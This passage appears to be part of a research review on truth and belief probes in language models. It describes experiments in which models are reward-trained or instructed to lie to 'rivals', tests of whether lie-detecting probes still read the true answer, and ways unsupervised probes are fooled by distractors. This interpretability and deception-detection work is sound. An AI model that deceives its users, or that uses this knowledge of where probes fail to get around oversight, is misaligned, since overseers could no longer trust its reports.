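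Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Beliefs in feedback* that hiding a source complicates a model's representation in this way. They trained transformers on the outputs of two simple machines that respond to each other. The optimal beliefs separate and take 8 dimensions when both machines' outputs are visible, but become correlated and take about 22 when one machine's outputs are missing. The trained models needed 16 dimensions on average in the first case and 27 in the second, again for 95% of the variation. The number of dimensions varied widely between the randomly drawn processes, but the model trained without one machine's outputs used more dimensions in all ten comparisons on the same process.

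In another process with both outputs visible, Ehrlich and colleagues also replaced the model's belief about one machine with its belief from a different sequence, leaving its belief about the other machine in place. The model's predictions moved about 98% of the way to those given by Bayes's rule for the new combination of beliefs. Some other processes did not respond well to this intervention, so finding separate directions for two beliefs does not guarantee that each can be controlled separately.

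### Steering the belief in a common cause

In Mohammadpour and Franke's process, two "child" variables usually copy the value of their common cause, the "parent". Mohammadpour and Franke change a model's belief about the parent and check two predictions that depend on it. Each of the three contexts has its own six symbols, one for each value of each variable.

Bayes's rule is easy to check by hand when each child copies the parent with probability 0.8 and the parent is equally likely to be "plus" or "minus". If one child is "plus", the parent is "plus" with probability 0.8. The other child is then "plus" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which is lower because that child may not copy the parent. If both children are "plus", the odds that the parent is "plus" are 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94.

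If one child is "plus" and the researcher then moves the activations along the belief direction, in steps worth one child's evidence each, the two predictions should be:

| Steps added | Parent is "plus" | Other child is "plus" |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.76 |

The prediction for the parent approaches certainty as the researcher adds steps, but the prediction for the other child cannot exceed 0.8. In the models of Mohammadpour and Franke, the two predictions followed this relationship over the whole range of steps, most closely in the context where children copy the parent 90% of the time.

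The models seem to calculate the belief quite differently from the formula. Each symbol's vector has one part for its variable and another for its value. The only attention layer that matters averages the two symbols so far with nearly equal weights. Two "plus" children therefore have the same average value as one "plus" child, and if two children disagree, their values cancel, so the belief direction has only three levels.

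In each context, the three parts that identify the variables add up to zero after centring, so the average of any two is minus half of the third. This makes the vector shorter after two symbols, so the final layer normalisation enlarges the belief signal. The number of symbols therefore determines the gain, whether or not they agree. As in the cancellation mechanism for paired facts, the length of the vector carries information that affects the output only through normalisation.

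A further test supported this account, because a step along the belief direction moved the prediction for the parent more after two symbols than after one, and the ratio was almost exactly what normalisation would produce.

The method generalised well but not perfectly to the held-out contexts, where the models never learned to predict the parent from both children. They still identified the next symbol's variable correctly and gave the parent the right probability after one child. After two agreeing children, their confidence was too low because the shrinkage that produces the gain was only 67% as large as in the fully trained contexts. Mohammadpour and Franke traced this shortfall to many small misalignments between the models' components.

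Two features of the training data limit what the experiment shows about hidden variables. First, the parent appears as a symbol in every group, so the model is trained directly to predict it. A comparable corpus about truth would print "true" or "false" next to each statement, which real text rarely does. Second, the order of the symbols is random, so a chain in which the first child influences the parent and the parent influences the second child would produce the same data. The models represent a variable that links the two children, but they could not learn from the corpus that this variable is a cause.

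### What a process with true and false statements would need

None of these processes contains true or false statements. The states of Mess3 are not claims, and a difference between a child and its parent is not an error like Otto's when he writes that copper is magnetic. The experiments provide evidence that transformers can represent and use beliefs about hidden variables, but they do not show that a truth direction in any model is such a belief.

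To include truth, a process would need facts that don't depend on what an agent writes about them. The lamp document has this property, since the lamp is on or off whatever Nora or Otto claims. The four combinations of author and lamp state are ordinary hidden states, so the usual formula gives the optimal belief after every sentence. The text after a statement would also have to depend on the agent and the truth value in different ways. For example, the document could later report whether the lamp lit the room, which depends only on the lamp, and then quote the author on another subject, which depends only on the author. Without the report about the room, keeping track of the truth value would not help the model predict later text.

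Such a corpus would provide separate targets for an intervention. After the photograph in the example, the probability that the author's next statement on a new subject is true should be 0.9 × 0.74 + 0.1 × 0.26 = 0.69. Making the model certain that the author is Nora, without changing its belief about the lamp, should raise this probability to 0.9 and leave the prediction about the lit room unchanged. Changing only the belief about the lamp should change the prediction about the lit room and leave the probability at 0.69. A direction that changes both predictions would mix the two variables.

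The truth directions in the literature mostly concern lasting facts, such as which country Toronto is in, that a model learns during training rather than from the prompt. The optimal belief about such a fact depends on the whole training corpus. If a claim was equally likely to be true or false, and the only evidence is two statements by Nora affirming it, the odds are 81 to 1 in its favour. Researchers could plant thousands of such claims with different amounts of support and test whether a probe's score rises with the calculated odds. The experiments on belief geometry have not done this. They calculate optimal beliefs afresh for each sequence, assuming a reader who already knows how the process works.

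Natural wording is also difficult to handle, because nobody can write down the complete process behind English text. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoids this problem by adding one hidden variable to the output of an existing language model, Gemma-2-2B. The variable has eight states arranged in a ring, and at each token it stays in the same state with probability 0.95 or moves to a neighbouring one. Each state pushes the model's activations along a different direction, which makes some words slightly more likely, but the text still looks ordinary. Jerpelea can compute the optimal belief by running the model in all eight states and comparing the probabilities it gives to the actual next word in each.

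Jerpelea then trained a new model with 110 million parameters on about 100 million tokens of this text. A linear regression on its activations explained 49% of the variation in the optimal beliefs and identified the current state 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for the optimal belief itself. This is a much looser match than with Mess3. Most of it does not depend on the ring, since a second model, whose training text jumped at random between the same eight states, reached 41% and 52% on the same documents. The difference between the two models disappeared in the part of each document before the first change of state, where knowing the ring cannot help, which supports the view that the first model had learned how the states follow each other.

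The same approach could plant an agent in natural text, with one state in which it writes mostly truths and another in which it writes mostly falsehoods. The calculation would be exact only if the state affected nothing except the next word. Jerpelea ensured this by recomputing the earlier text without any push before choosing each word. Truth would still have to be recorded separately from the state, because a push towards falsehood changes the probabilities of words but does not determine whether the finished sentence is false. The writing model could also make a mistake while trying to state the truth. Researchers would therefore have to label every statement by checking it against a list of facts fixed in advance.

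## A game that separates the true answer from the required answer

Researchers can also plant a variable in an existing language model's prompts, without controlling its training text. Dylan Jayabahu did this in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, using models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, to find out what a truth probe measures when a model lies.

### One pair of trials

Each prompt states a secret bit, which is either 0 or 1, as the value of an "access flag". The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. A good player reports the bit to an ally and the opposite value to a rival. The model has to answer in a code that changes from trial to trial. In this pair, K stands for 1 and L for 0:

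| Label | An ally asks | A rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 1 |
| Required answer | 1 | 0 |
| Letter for the required answer | K | L |
| Model's actual answer | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

The two prompts differ only in one word, "ally" or "rival". The first three labels follow from the rules of the game, so they are known even if the model plays badly.

Some models learned to play through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it earns more reward. They gained 1 point for telling an ally the truth and 1.5 for misleading a rival. They lost 1 point for misleading an ally and 2 for telling a rival the truth. Other models had no such training and were only told to lie to rivals.

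Jayabahu fitted logistic regression probes to the residual stream at the last position of the prompt, just before the answer. In a typical run of 1,000 trials, he fitted one probe to the roughly 350 ally trials in the training portion and a second, mixed probe to all 700 training trials. He then tested how well both probes identified the true bit on about 150 new rival trials.

### Why the two scores add up to one

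On ally trials the true bit always equals the required answer, so fitting a probe to either label gives the same probe.

On rival trials the required answer is always the opposite of the true bit. Pick one rival trial at random from those with a true bit of 1 and another from those with a true bit of 0, and call the probe's scores for them s₁ and s₀. Counting ties as half,

AUROC against truth = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

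The required answer is 1 exactly when the true bit is 0, so the two groups swap places:

AUROC against the required answer = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

When the required answer is the opposite of the true bit, a score's AUROC against truth and its AUROC against the required answer add up to 1. This is because, in any pair of trials with different true bits, either one trial scores higher, which counts toward only one of the AUROCs, or the two tie, which counts as half toward each. Suppose two trials with a true bit of 1 score 0.2 and 0.6, and two with a true bit of 0 score 0.5 and 0.9. The trial with a true bit of 1 scores higher in one of the four pairs with different true bits, so the AUROC is 0.25 against truth and 0.75 against the required answer.

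Jayabahu confirmed the sum for 751 combinations of model configuration and layer. This checks only the code, because the sum holds for any such probe, including a useless one that scores 0.5 on both.

### What a score near zero leaves open

If a truth probe scores 0.006 on a lying model, the model's activations must contain something closely related to the true bit. If they contained no information about the bit, the probe would score about 0.5. Instead, it ranks nearly every pair of rival trials in the wrong order, and reversing its sign would give 0.994. The activations could contain the bit itself or only the required answer, which is the bit's opposite on every rival trial.

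Fitting a probe to both kinds of trial can separate these possibilities. If an ally counts as 0 and a rival as 1, the true bit is the exclusive-or of role and required answer, meaning that it is 1 when exactly one of them is 1:

| Role | Required answer | True bit |
|---|---|---|
| Ally (0) | 0 | 0 |
| Ally (0) | 1 | 1 |
| Rival (1) | 0 | 1 |
| Rival (1) | 1 | 0 |

As with the paired facts of Ravfogel and colleagues, no weighted sum of role and required answer can reproduce the last column, because the scores of the two middle rows always add up to the same total as those of the two outer rows. A linear probe that works for both roles must use additional information, such as a separate record of the bit.

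### Why the letters change

In a simpler version of the game, the model answers with the digit itself. The required answer is then the next token, so a probe close to the output could succeed just by detecting that token. When the answers are letter codes that change at random, a direction for "K" can't be used to tell whether the required answer is 0 or 1. The correlation between the required answer and the letter's place in the alphabet was between −0.05 and −0.01 in the main comparisons. In the last layer of one Mistral-7B model, separate probes recovered both the letter (AUROC 0.975) and the true bit (1.000).

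The codes also reveal a model that always gives the same letter, but not one that always gives the same value, because the letter for that value keeps changing. Two of the trained models always gave the same value with rivals.

### Probes fitted with and without rival trials

These are some of the AUROCs for the true bit on rival trials, measured at the last layer:

| Model | Source of the lying | False answers to rivals | Probe fitted on allies only | Mixed probe |
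|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, three training seeds | Reward | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Reward | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, first setting | Reward | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Instruction | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, second setting | Reward | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | Reward | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The bit was readable in all of these models, including those where the ally-only probe ranked almost everything backwards. The mixed probe's fitting set added labelled rival trials and was also about twice as large. Jayabahu did not compare sets of equal size, so it is less clear how much each change contributed. Labelled rival trials are also hard to obtain in practice, because someone watching for a model's first lie has no examples of its lies.

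The records don't include the mixed probe's scores on new ally trials. Those scores matter because a probe for the required answer with its sign reversed would also score 1.000 on rival trials. The mixed probe is unlikely to be such a reversed copy, because the cosine between the two probes' directions at the last layer was 0.53 to 0.59 in four reward-trained models, and a reversed copy would give about −1.

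In the reward-trained Gemma models, the ally-only probe predicted the true bit well up to layer 16 of 42 and reversed only in later layers. In one of these models, its AUROC was 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.008 at layer 27. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, pointed out that a probe fitted on examples a model answers correctly could be detecting either the correct answer or the model's output. They too found that probes recovered the correct answer better from middle layers. A plausible reason is that the model first retrieves the bit and later turns it into an answer.

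Very early layers can also mislead, as the reversal on negated sentences showed. Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 7, the direction that reverses on negated sentences explained about 38% of the truth-related variation, while a direction that works for both plain and negated sentences explained about 10%. The direction that works for both explained more than the reversing direction only in the middle layers.

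### Models whose probes did not reverse

The last two models in the table had learned to give every rival the same answer, which was always 1 for the Llama model and always 0 for the Mistral model. Each was wrong about half the time because the bit was 0 about half the time. Splitting the error rate by the true bit shows that the Llama model answered rivals correctly on every trial with a bit of 1 and on none with a bit of 0, whereas the overall rate near 50% looks like occasional lying.

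In models that always lie to rivals, the required answer is also the actual answer, so the results cannot show which one a reversed probe follows. The instructed Gemma model lies less consistently, so its results offer a hint. If a probe read only the model's final choice of 0 or 1, its AUROC against truth would equal the share of truthful answers, averaged over the two bits, which is about 0.20 for this model. The ally-only probe scored 0.015, much closer to the 0 expected from a probe for the required answer. But it might instead have read how strongly the model leaned towards each answer, which can rank trials that end in the same choice. For the two models that always give the same answer, a probe for the actual answer should score 0.5 and a probe for the required answer 0. The probes scored 0.815 and 0.969, which fit neither, so they probably still read the bit.

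The reversal can be sudden. In three training runs of Llama-3.1-8B on the version without codes, the ally-only probe scored 1.000 at the last layer until the model was lying to rivals at least 90% of the time. In one run, the score then fell from 0.828 to 0.372 while the rate of lying rose only from 95.9% to 96.4%, and the score soon reached 0. The bit remained readable in the middle layers throughout, although the last-layer scores alone could suggest that the model had abruptly learned to hide the truth.

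### Refitted and frozen probes

To compare prompts, a researcher must also choose between fitting a new probe for each prompt and reusing an old one. Jayabahu tried both on Llama-3.1-8B, using 15 versions of the instruction to lie to rivals and the same model weights. The frozen probe was fitted on the ally trials of one version and reused for the other 14. The refitted probes were fitted separately on each version's ally trials.

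On rival trials, the refitted probes scored from 0.080 to 1.000, while the frozen probe scored from 0.875 to 1.000. The gap was largest for the most forceful instruction, which required a lie to every rival. Both probes classified all the new ally trials for that instruction correctly, but on its rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986. Both probes were tested on identical activations, so the difference came from the probes. The model's behaviour doesn't explain the low score either, since another version led to almost the same rate of lying (80.3% against 80.5%) and its refitted probe scored 0.998.

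Frozen probes can also fail. In a harder version of the game, where the model has to work out the bit, a mixed probe fitted on the ordinary game and then frozen fell to 0.282 on a reward-trained Gemma model. A mixed probe refitted to the harder version reached 1.000. Researchers need both results to claim that a model's representation has changed, because the refitted probe tests whether any direction carries the bit under the new conditions and the frozen probe tests whether the old direction still does.

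In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect whether a prompt called for honesty or deception. The wording of the prompts used to fit the probes accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. Fitting with the default wording gave an AUROC of 0.374 on a set of lies told under pressure about facts the model knew. Fitting with prompts about lying under pressure gave 0.697 on the same responses. The second figure is optimistic because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best wording after testing all of them, but the rise from below chance to above it came entirely from changing the probe. Jayabahu does not claim that aliasing caused the below-chance score.

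### A bit that the model has to work out

The most serious limit of the main result is that the prompt states the bit, so a probe that recovers it perfectly may be detecting a copy of that digit. The harder version replaces the digit with a comparison. For example, one queue holds 74 items and another holds 21. The bit is 1 if the first queue holds fewer, so here it is 0. Other prompts use the opposite rule. The bit is the exclusive-or of which quantity is larger and which rule applies, so a weighted sum of these two facts cannot give the answer.

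In an instructed Gemma-2-9B model, the mixed probe did no better than guessing up to layer 16 but scored 1.000 from layer 24. When the bit was stated outright, it was readable by layer 4. Other probes could read perfectly which quantity was larger and which rule applied at layers 8 and 16, before the mixed probe could read the bit. A frozen probe also scored 0.93 to 0.98 from layer 28 onwards on two kinds of comparison it had not been fitted on. These results are good evidence that the probe reads the result of a computation, at least in this model.

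The evidence about lying is weaker. The Gemma model misled rivals on 54.5% of trials and gave allies the right answer on only 73.3%. Its ally-only probe fell no lower than 0.374. A Qwen2.5-14B model played somewhat better, and its probe fell to 0.285. Three attempts to teach models this version of the game through rewards failed, so the contrast between 0.006 and 1.000 has no counterpart for a bit that the model has to infer.

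### Interventions that could not settle use

Jayabahu tried three kinds of intervention, but none could show whether a model uses the bit that the mixed probe reads. The first removed a truth direction from the activations. The model's behaviour hardly changed, but a newly fitted probe still recovered the bit perfectly, so the intervention had not removed it. The second replaced the whole residual stream on a rival trial with the one from an ally trial. This reversed at least 95% of the answers in matched Gemma and Qwen models, but it also replaced everything else in the activations, including the role.

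The third added a direction to the activations in varying amounts. At layer 32 of the instructed Gemma model, the ally-only direction raised the share of truthful answers from 16% to 93% on rival trials where the bit was 1. The mixed direction raised it only from 37% to 52%, although it was the better guide to the truth. Both results are hard to interpret because every trial received the same push. A push towards the answer 1 raises the share of truthful answers when the bit is 1, even if the direction is unrelated to truth.

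A better test would steer the model on both ally and rival trials. Before the model combines the bit with the role, a researcher would change the score along a direction from its usual value for 0 to its usual value for 1. If the later layers use the direction as the true bit, the answer should change from 0 to 1 for an ally and from 1 to 0 for a rival. If they use it as the required answer, the answer should change from 0 to 1 for both. These experiments steered the model only on rival trials, so they could not make this comparison.

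### The same ambiguity with real facts

Similar reversals occur with ordinary true and false statements. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) fitted probes to LLaMA-2-70b-chat under a prompt that asked for honesty and tested them under one that asked for lies. After about layer 23, the accuracy of many probes fell, in some cases to 10%. They suggest that the model first estimates the truth and then negates it. But under the honest prompt the true label is also the required answer, so the probes after layer 23 may have been detecting the required answer rather than the truth.

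In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) fitted separate probes under truthful, neutral and deceptive prompts, and could predict the "True" or "False" output of two models under all three. They infer that the models preserve the factual information when lying. However, a deceptive prompt requires the opposite of the truth on every statement, so a probe fitted only to such prompts cannot separate the true answer from the required one. A single probe fitted to the truth under both truthful and deceptive prompts would be a stronger test.

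The sum of the two AUROCs is also useful when nobody is lying. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, asked four models questions about mathematics and film actors, kept one right and one wrong answer to each question, and had each model judge whether the answers were correct. The test cases were right answers that the model confidently rejected and wrong answers that it confidently accepted, so correctness was always the opposite of the model's judgement.

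Lu took the difference between the average activations of right and wrong answers in one subject and tested that direction on the other subject, using cases where the model's judgement conflicted with correctness. In all eight tests, the direction followed the model's judgement, with AUROCs of 0.567 to 0.874. Its AUROCs for correctness were only 0.126 to 0.433, even though Lu used only correctness labels to fit it. The test cases come from a selected group of questions that the model answered both rightly and wrongly, so they don't show how often such conflicts arise in normal use. Lu also measured the model's judgement instead of planting it, so the direction could follow something else that influences that judgement, such as how familiar an answer is.

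## Planted characters and distracting features in pretrained models

Two papers from December 2023 had already added known variables to pretrained models. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer as two characters, one always right and one often wrong. They then tested whether a probe fitted on the first character would still find the truth when the second answered. Farquhar and colleagues planted irrelevant words and opinions in prompts to test whether a method that needs no labels finds the truth.

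### One model, two characters

In the data of Mallen and colleagues, every question names either Alice or Bob. Fine-tuning taught the model to answer correctly when the name was Alice and to follow a fixed wrong rule when it was Bob. There were 12 datasets, including these:

| Task | Alice's answer depends on | Bob's answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a sum | Whether the result is right | Whether it is the right result with its first digit raised by one |
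| Comparing two sentences | Whether the first implies the second | Whether the second contains a negation word |
| Judging a product review | Its sentiment | Whether it contains any of 2,000 positive words |
| Locating a city | Whether it is in the northern hemisphere | Whether its longitude is above zero |

Alice therefore accepts "31 + 25 = 56" and rejects "31 + 25 = 66", and Bob does the opposite. Both reject "31 + 25 = 57". Mallen and colleagues wanted Bob's errors to be plausible mistakes, so his answers are not simply the reverse of the truth. They fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each dataset separately, which gave 96 fine-tuned models.

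Truth and the model's answer cannot be told apart on Alice's questions, as in the ally rounds of *The Truth Was Never Gone*, but Bob's questions separate them. To compare tasks, Mallen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between two AUROCs each probe closed. The lower AUROC, which averaged 0.53, came from a probe fitted to Bob's answers on Bob's questions and scored against the truth. For sums it was only 0.26, because Bob rejects every correct sum. The upper AUROC, which averaged 0.89, came from a probe fitted to the truth on Alice's questions.

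They compared seven types of linear probe. Three read the activations at the end of the question. The other four used contrast pairs, the same question completed once with each possible answer. The last two types in the table need labels only to decide which end of the direction means "true".

| Type of probe | Gap closed, Alice to Bob | Gap closed, Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
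| Logistic regression, contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference in means, contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Difference in means | 76% | 69% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 73% | 60% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 66% | 54% |
| Top principal component | 66% | 54% |

The best probe closed 89% of the gap, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.85 on Bob's questions, even though its training data included no questions with Bob's name.

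The last column shows a harder test, which represents a situation where people can check only easy answers and the model may be wrong about the rest. "Easy" means the easiest quarter of a dataset and "hard" the hardest quarter, judged for example by the size of the numbers in a sum. The best probe still reached an AUROC of 0.79, but the hard questions were not much harder for the models. A probe fitted to the truth reached 0.87 on Alice's hard questions, compared with 0.89 on her questions overall, so this experiment provides little evidence about questions near the limit of a model's ability.

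### The effect of depth

These figures depend on the layer, and the middle layers worked best. Early layers contained little information about the answer. Probes from later layers were less predictable and sometimes followed the model's output when the name changed to Bob.

Someone who distrusts a model has no reliable labels for the cases where it is wrong, so they cannot choose the layer by testing on those cases. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose it using only the data on which the probe was fitted. Their rule takes the earliest layer whose AUROC exceeds 0.5 by at least 95% of the best layer's margin. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, the rule picks the first layer that reaches 0.88. The rule worked well here, but it assumes that the model computes the truth before it computes the character's answer. If the first word showed that Bob was answering, a model could apply his rule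 without ever computing the truth.

The truth could still be read from the last layer. When Mallen and colleagues fitted a probe there with correct labels on Bob's questions, it reached 0.862, close to the 0.867 on Alice's. The late probes fitted on Alice's questions failed because they used a direction that no longer followed the truth when Bob was answering.

The two label-free methods rarely switched to following the output. Probes that scored higher on Alice's questions also tended to score higher on Bob's, so a user could tell more easily which to trust. But the methods were less accurate to begin with. Although their main attraction is that they can use unlabelled data, they got worse when Mallen and colleagues fitted them to all the questions, including Bob's. The share of the gap they closed on Bob's hard questions fell from 54% to 15% for contrast-consistent search and from 54% to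 36% for the principal component.

### What the two names separate

Truth is easiest to tell apart from Bob's answer on questions where he and Alice disagree. When Mallen and colleagues scored their probes on only these questions, the probes trained on Alice's questions still favoured her answers.

Alice is never wrong, so her answer always matches the truth. A probe that works on Bob's questions could therefore be reading either the truth or what Alice would have said. The second is plausible, since Mallen and colleagues considered that a model might represent every character's answer, whichever character is named. Giving Alice some errors would separate the two. If she were wrong about subtraction, a researcher could fit a probe to her addition problems and test it on Bob's subtraction problems, where her answer would differ from the truth.

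Bob's answer is tied to the output the model was trained to give for Bob and, in many tasks, to an obvious property of the text. Probes fitted to Bob's answers on questions with his name did not follow the model's output when the name changed to Alice. Similarly, the arithmetic agents' true and false answers were both readable whichever agent was writing. But a pretrained model probably represents the word "not" even without fine-tuning on Bob. Fitting the same probe before fine-tuning would show how much of Bob's answer was already readable.

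Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that flagged inputs whose probe scores across all layers looked unlike those on Alice's easy questions. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. If it were responding only to Bob's name, it should have worked equally well on every dataset. With logistic regression probes, however, it reached at least 0.94 on the tasks where the two characters clearly behaved differently and only 0.78 to 0.85 on the three where they did not. This suggests that it detected a change in behaviour, although a second truthful character would have been a more direct control.

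The interventions are less informative. Mallen and colleagues reflected activations across their mean along a probe's direction and measured how well the output still matched Bob's labels on his questions. Directions found by difference in means had much larger effects than those found by logistic regression, as Marks and Tegmark had also found. The effects were fairly small in the middle layers, where the probes transferred best. Even a large effect would be hard to interpret because, as with the secret bit, a test on one role alone cannot show whether the model uses the direction as truth.

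### A search without labels

The best probes in this comparison needed correct labels. Burns and colleagues had designed their label-free method, contrast-consistent search, for cases where nobody can supply such labels. They reasoned that truth follows logical rules that few other features in a model follow. One such rule is that the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to one.

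Take a film review followed by the claim that its sentiment is "positive", and the same review followed by "negative". Call these texts x⁺ and x⁻. The method first subtracts the average activation of all the texts ending in "positive" from each of them, and does the same for those ending in "negative". Otherwise the easiest difference to find would be the last word. It then looks for a linear probe p that makes the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

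L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, which includes the case where the probe always outputs 0.5. The second term penalises that probe with a loss of 0.25 and favours probes that give one of the two texts a probability close to zero. The probe's prediction for a review is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻).

Now suppose that there are two reviews, both positive, and that someone adds "Banana" to the end of both texts about the first and "Shed" to the end of both texts about the second. Three probes might give these outputs:

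| Text | Truth | Word, reversed for "negative" | Word only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review 1, "positive", Banana | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Review 1, "negative", Banana | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Review 2, "positive", Shed | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Review 2, "negative", Shed | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average loss | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

For the second probe, the loss on the first review is [1 − (1 − 0)]² + min{1, 0}² = 0, and on the second it is [0 − (1 − 1)]² + min{0, 1}² = 0. Its final answers are 1 for Banana and 0 for Shed, so it has zero loss even though it classifies the reviews by a meaningless word. The third probe fails because it gives the same output for both halves of a pair. The loss therefore requires only that a feature take opposite values on the two halves of each pair, and any yes-or-no property of the review can be turned into such a feature.

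### What the proof does and does not establish

Farquhar and colleagues proved the general case in their first theorem. For any function h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, a probe that outputs h for x⁺ and 1 − h for x⁻ has zero loss, and its final answers match h.

Their second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Suppose a probe outputs 0.9 and 0.2 for a pair. Subtracting each number from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the final answer. The first term of the loss is 0.01 either way. The second term falls from 0.04 to 0.01, but only because the original formula lowers the loss for probabilities near 0 and not for those near 1. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this by also including 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) in the minimum, which makes the two losses equal. With this correction, any probe can be changed to give any desired set of answers by reversing its answers to selected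 questions, and the loss stays the same.

So a low loss is no evidence that a probe has found truth. But the theorems do not show that the method will find something other than truth. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe that produces an arbitrary set of answers might not be linear, and that even if it is, training might never reach it. If the activations have more dimensions than there are training texts, a linear probe can usually produce almost any set of answers on those texts, but most such probes would fail on new texts. Which feature a probe finds in practice depends on what stands out in the activations, and this has to be determined by experiment.

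### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues ran the Banana and Shed test on film reviews, using Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They assigned the two words to reviews at random, so neither was related to the sentiment. Label-free probes classified the reviews well without the extra words, but their accuracy fell to 50% when the words were added. The methods based on principal components and clustering sorted the reviews by the extra word rather than by sentiment. Contrast-consistent search gave mixed results over 50 runs that differed only in their random starting point, and in many runs it identified the word with 100% accuracy. Logistic regression with labels could still classify the sentiment, so the model still represented it.

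The result varied between models and datasets. When the task was to classify short texts by topic, Chinchilla's activations separated examples more strongly by the right answer than by the extra word, and some label-free probes did well. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, was also more resistant to the extra word.

The test with Alice's opinion used a more natural distraction. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, stated her opinion of the review, which was chosen at random, and then asked what "you" think. In Chinchilla, one mention of her opinion was enough to make the probes predict it, while T5-FLAN-XXL needed about five. But Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may not represent an opinion. When Alice "thinks it is positive" and the text ends with "positive", the same word appears twice, so a probe that detects repetition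 would produce the same results. Stating her view in other words, such as "Alice loved it", would distinguish the two explanations.

A third experiment came closer to that. The examples in the prompt showed an anti-capitalist Alice who gave wrong answers whenever a text was about a company. The prompt then presented a new text and ended with "Alice says". In Chinchilla, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes predicted her wrong answer for companies, while doing well on other topics. No repeated word can explain this. However, because of how the prompt ended, Alice's answer was also the answer the model had to give, and the experiment could not separate the two. The other label-free methods mostly gave the correct topic.

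### How a constant word becomes a changing feature

A linear probe can find the second column in the table even though the extra word is the same in both halves of a pair. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) explains how this can happen. Suppose that changing "negative" to "positive" moves the activations by a vector d₁ in texts with Banana and by a slightly different vector d₂ in texts with Shed. If the words are equally common, the normalisation step removes the average, (d₁ + d₂)/2. This leaves (d₁ − d₂)/2 in the Banana texts and (d₂ − d₁)/2 in the Shed texts. The remainder changes sign within each pair and between the two words, as the loss requires.

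This combination could be a side effect of how the model represents the individual features. A commenter on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (Marks, 2024) suggested that a model may represent one feature a little differently when another is present. Another commenter tried to read a combination of a name and a review's sentiment from a different model and got at most 75% accuracy. This is weak support, because a linear probe can reach 75% even if the model doesn't represent the combination.

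Laurito and colleagues based a remedy on their explanation. They averaged the two halves of each pair, grouped pairs with similar averages, and normalised each group separately. This removes d₁ from the Banana texts and d₂ from the Shed texts, eliminating the distraction. In Mistral-7B, the remedy raised the accuracy of contrast-consistent search on the extra-word test from 0.53 to 0.77, compared with 0.94 for logistic regression with labels.

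Laurito and colleagues also repeated the tests with Alice, on smaller models than Chinchilla. Her stated opinion often distracted the probes, but less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. Her dislike of companies did not distract them. Mistral-7B's own accuracy on company texts fell from 0.96 to 0.39 under the anti-capitalist prompt, while the principal-component probe still gave the correct topic every time, so the probe was evidently not just tracking the model's output. Laurito and colleagues suspect that the smaller model represents Alice's attitude less clearly.

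Grouping does not help when the prompt changes how prominent the truth itself is. On a set of tricky factual claims, the principal-component probe scored 0.66 with a plain prompt and 0.79 with instructions to take each claim literally and avoid common myths. Grouping did not change either score. Logistic regression scored 0.81 with both prompts, so the truth was equally readable under both even though its prominence differed.

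This may also explain why the label-free methods did worse when Mallen and colleagues included Bob's questions. With only Alice's questions, Alice's answer and the truth are the same feature. Adding Bob's introduces a second answer that flips between the two members of each pair. The effect of varied wording also fits this account. When Mallen and colleagues replaced a single question format with a mixture of at least ten in Mistral-7B, the share of the gap that contrast-consistent search closed fell from 67% to about zero.

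### Later tests with stronger distractions

The problem remained in more realistic data. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B one right and one wrong solution to each of a set of mathematics problems. They added a distraction to one of the two solutions at random. When the distraction was a character in the prompt agreeing with the solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

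They also used political statements with two uncorrelated labels, one for factual correctness and one for political leaning. Even when the prompt was about correctness, the predictions of nearly every method matched political leaning better. This was true even of a probe fitted with correct labels on an easy task, the number comparisons of Marks and Tegmark. Combining many principal-component probes helped on this dataset, but no method was reliable across all the tests.

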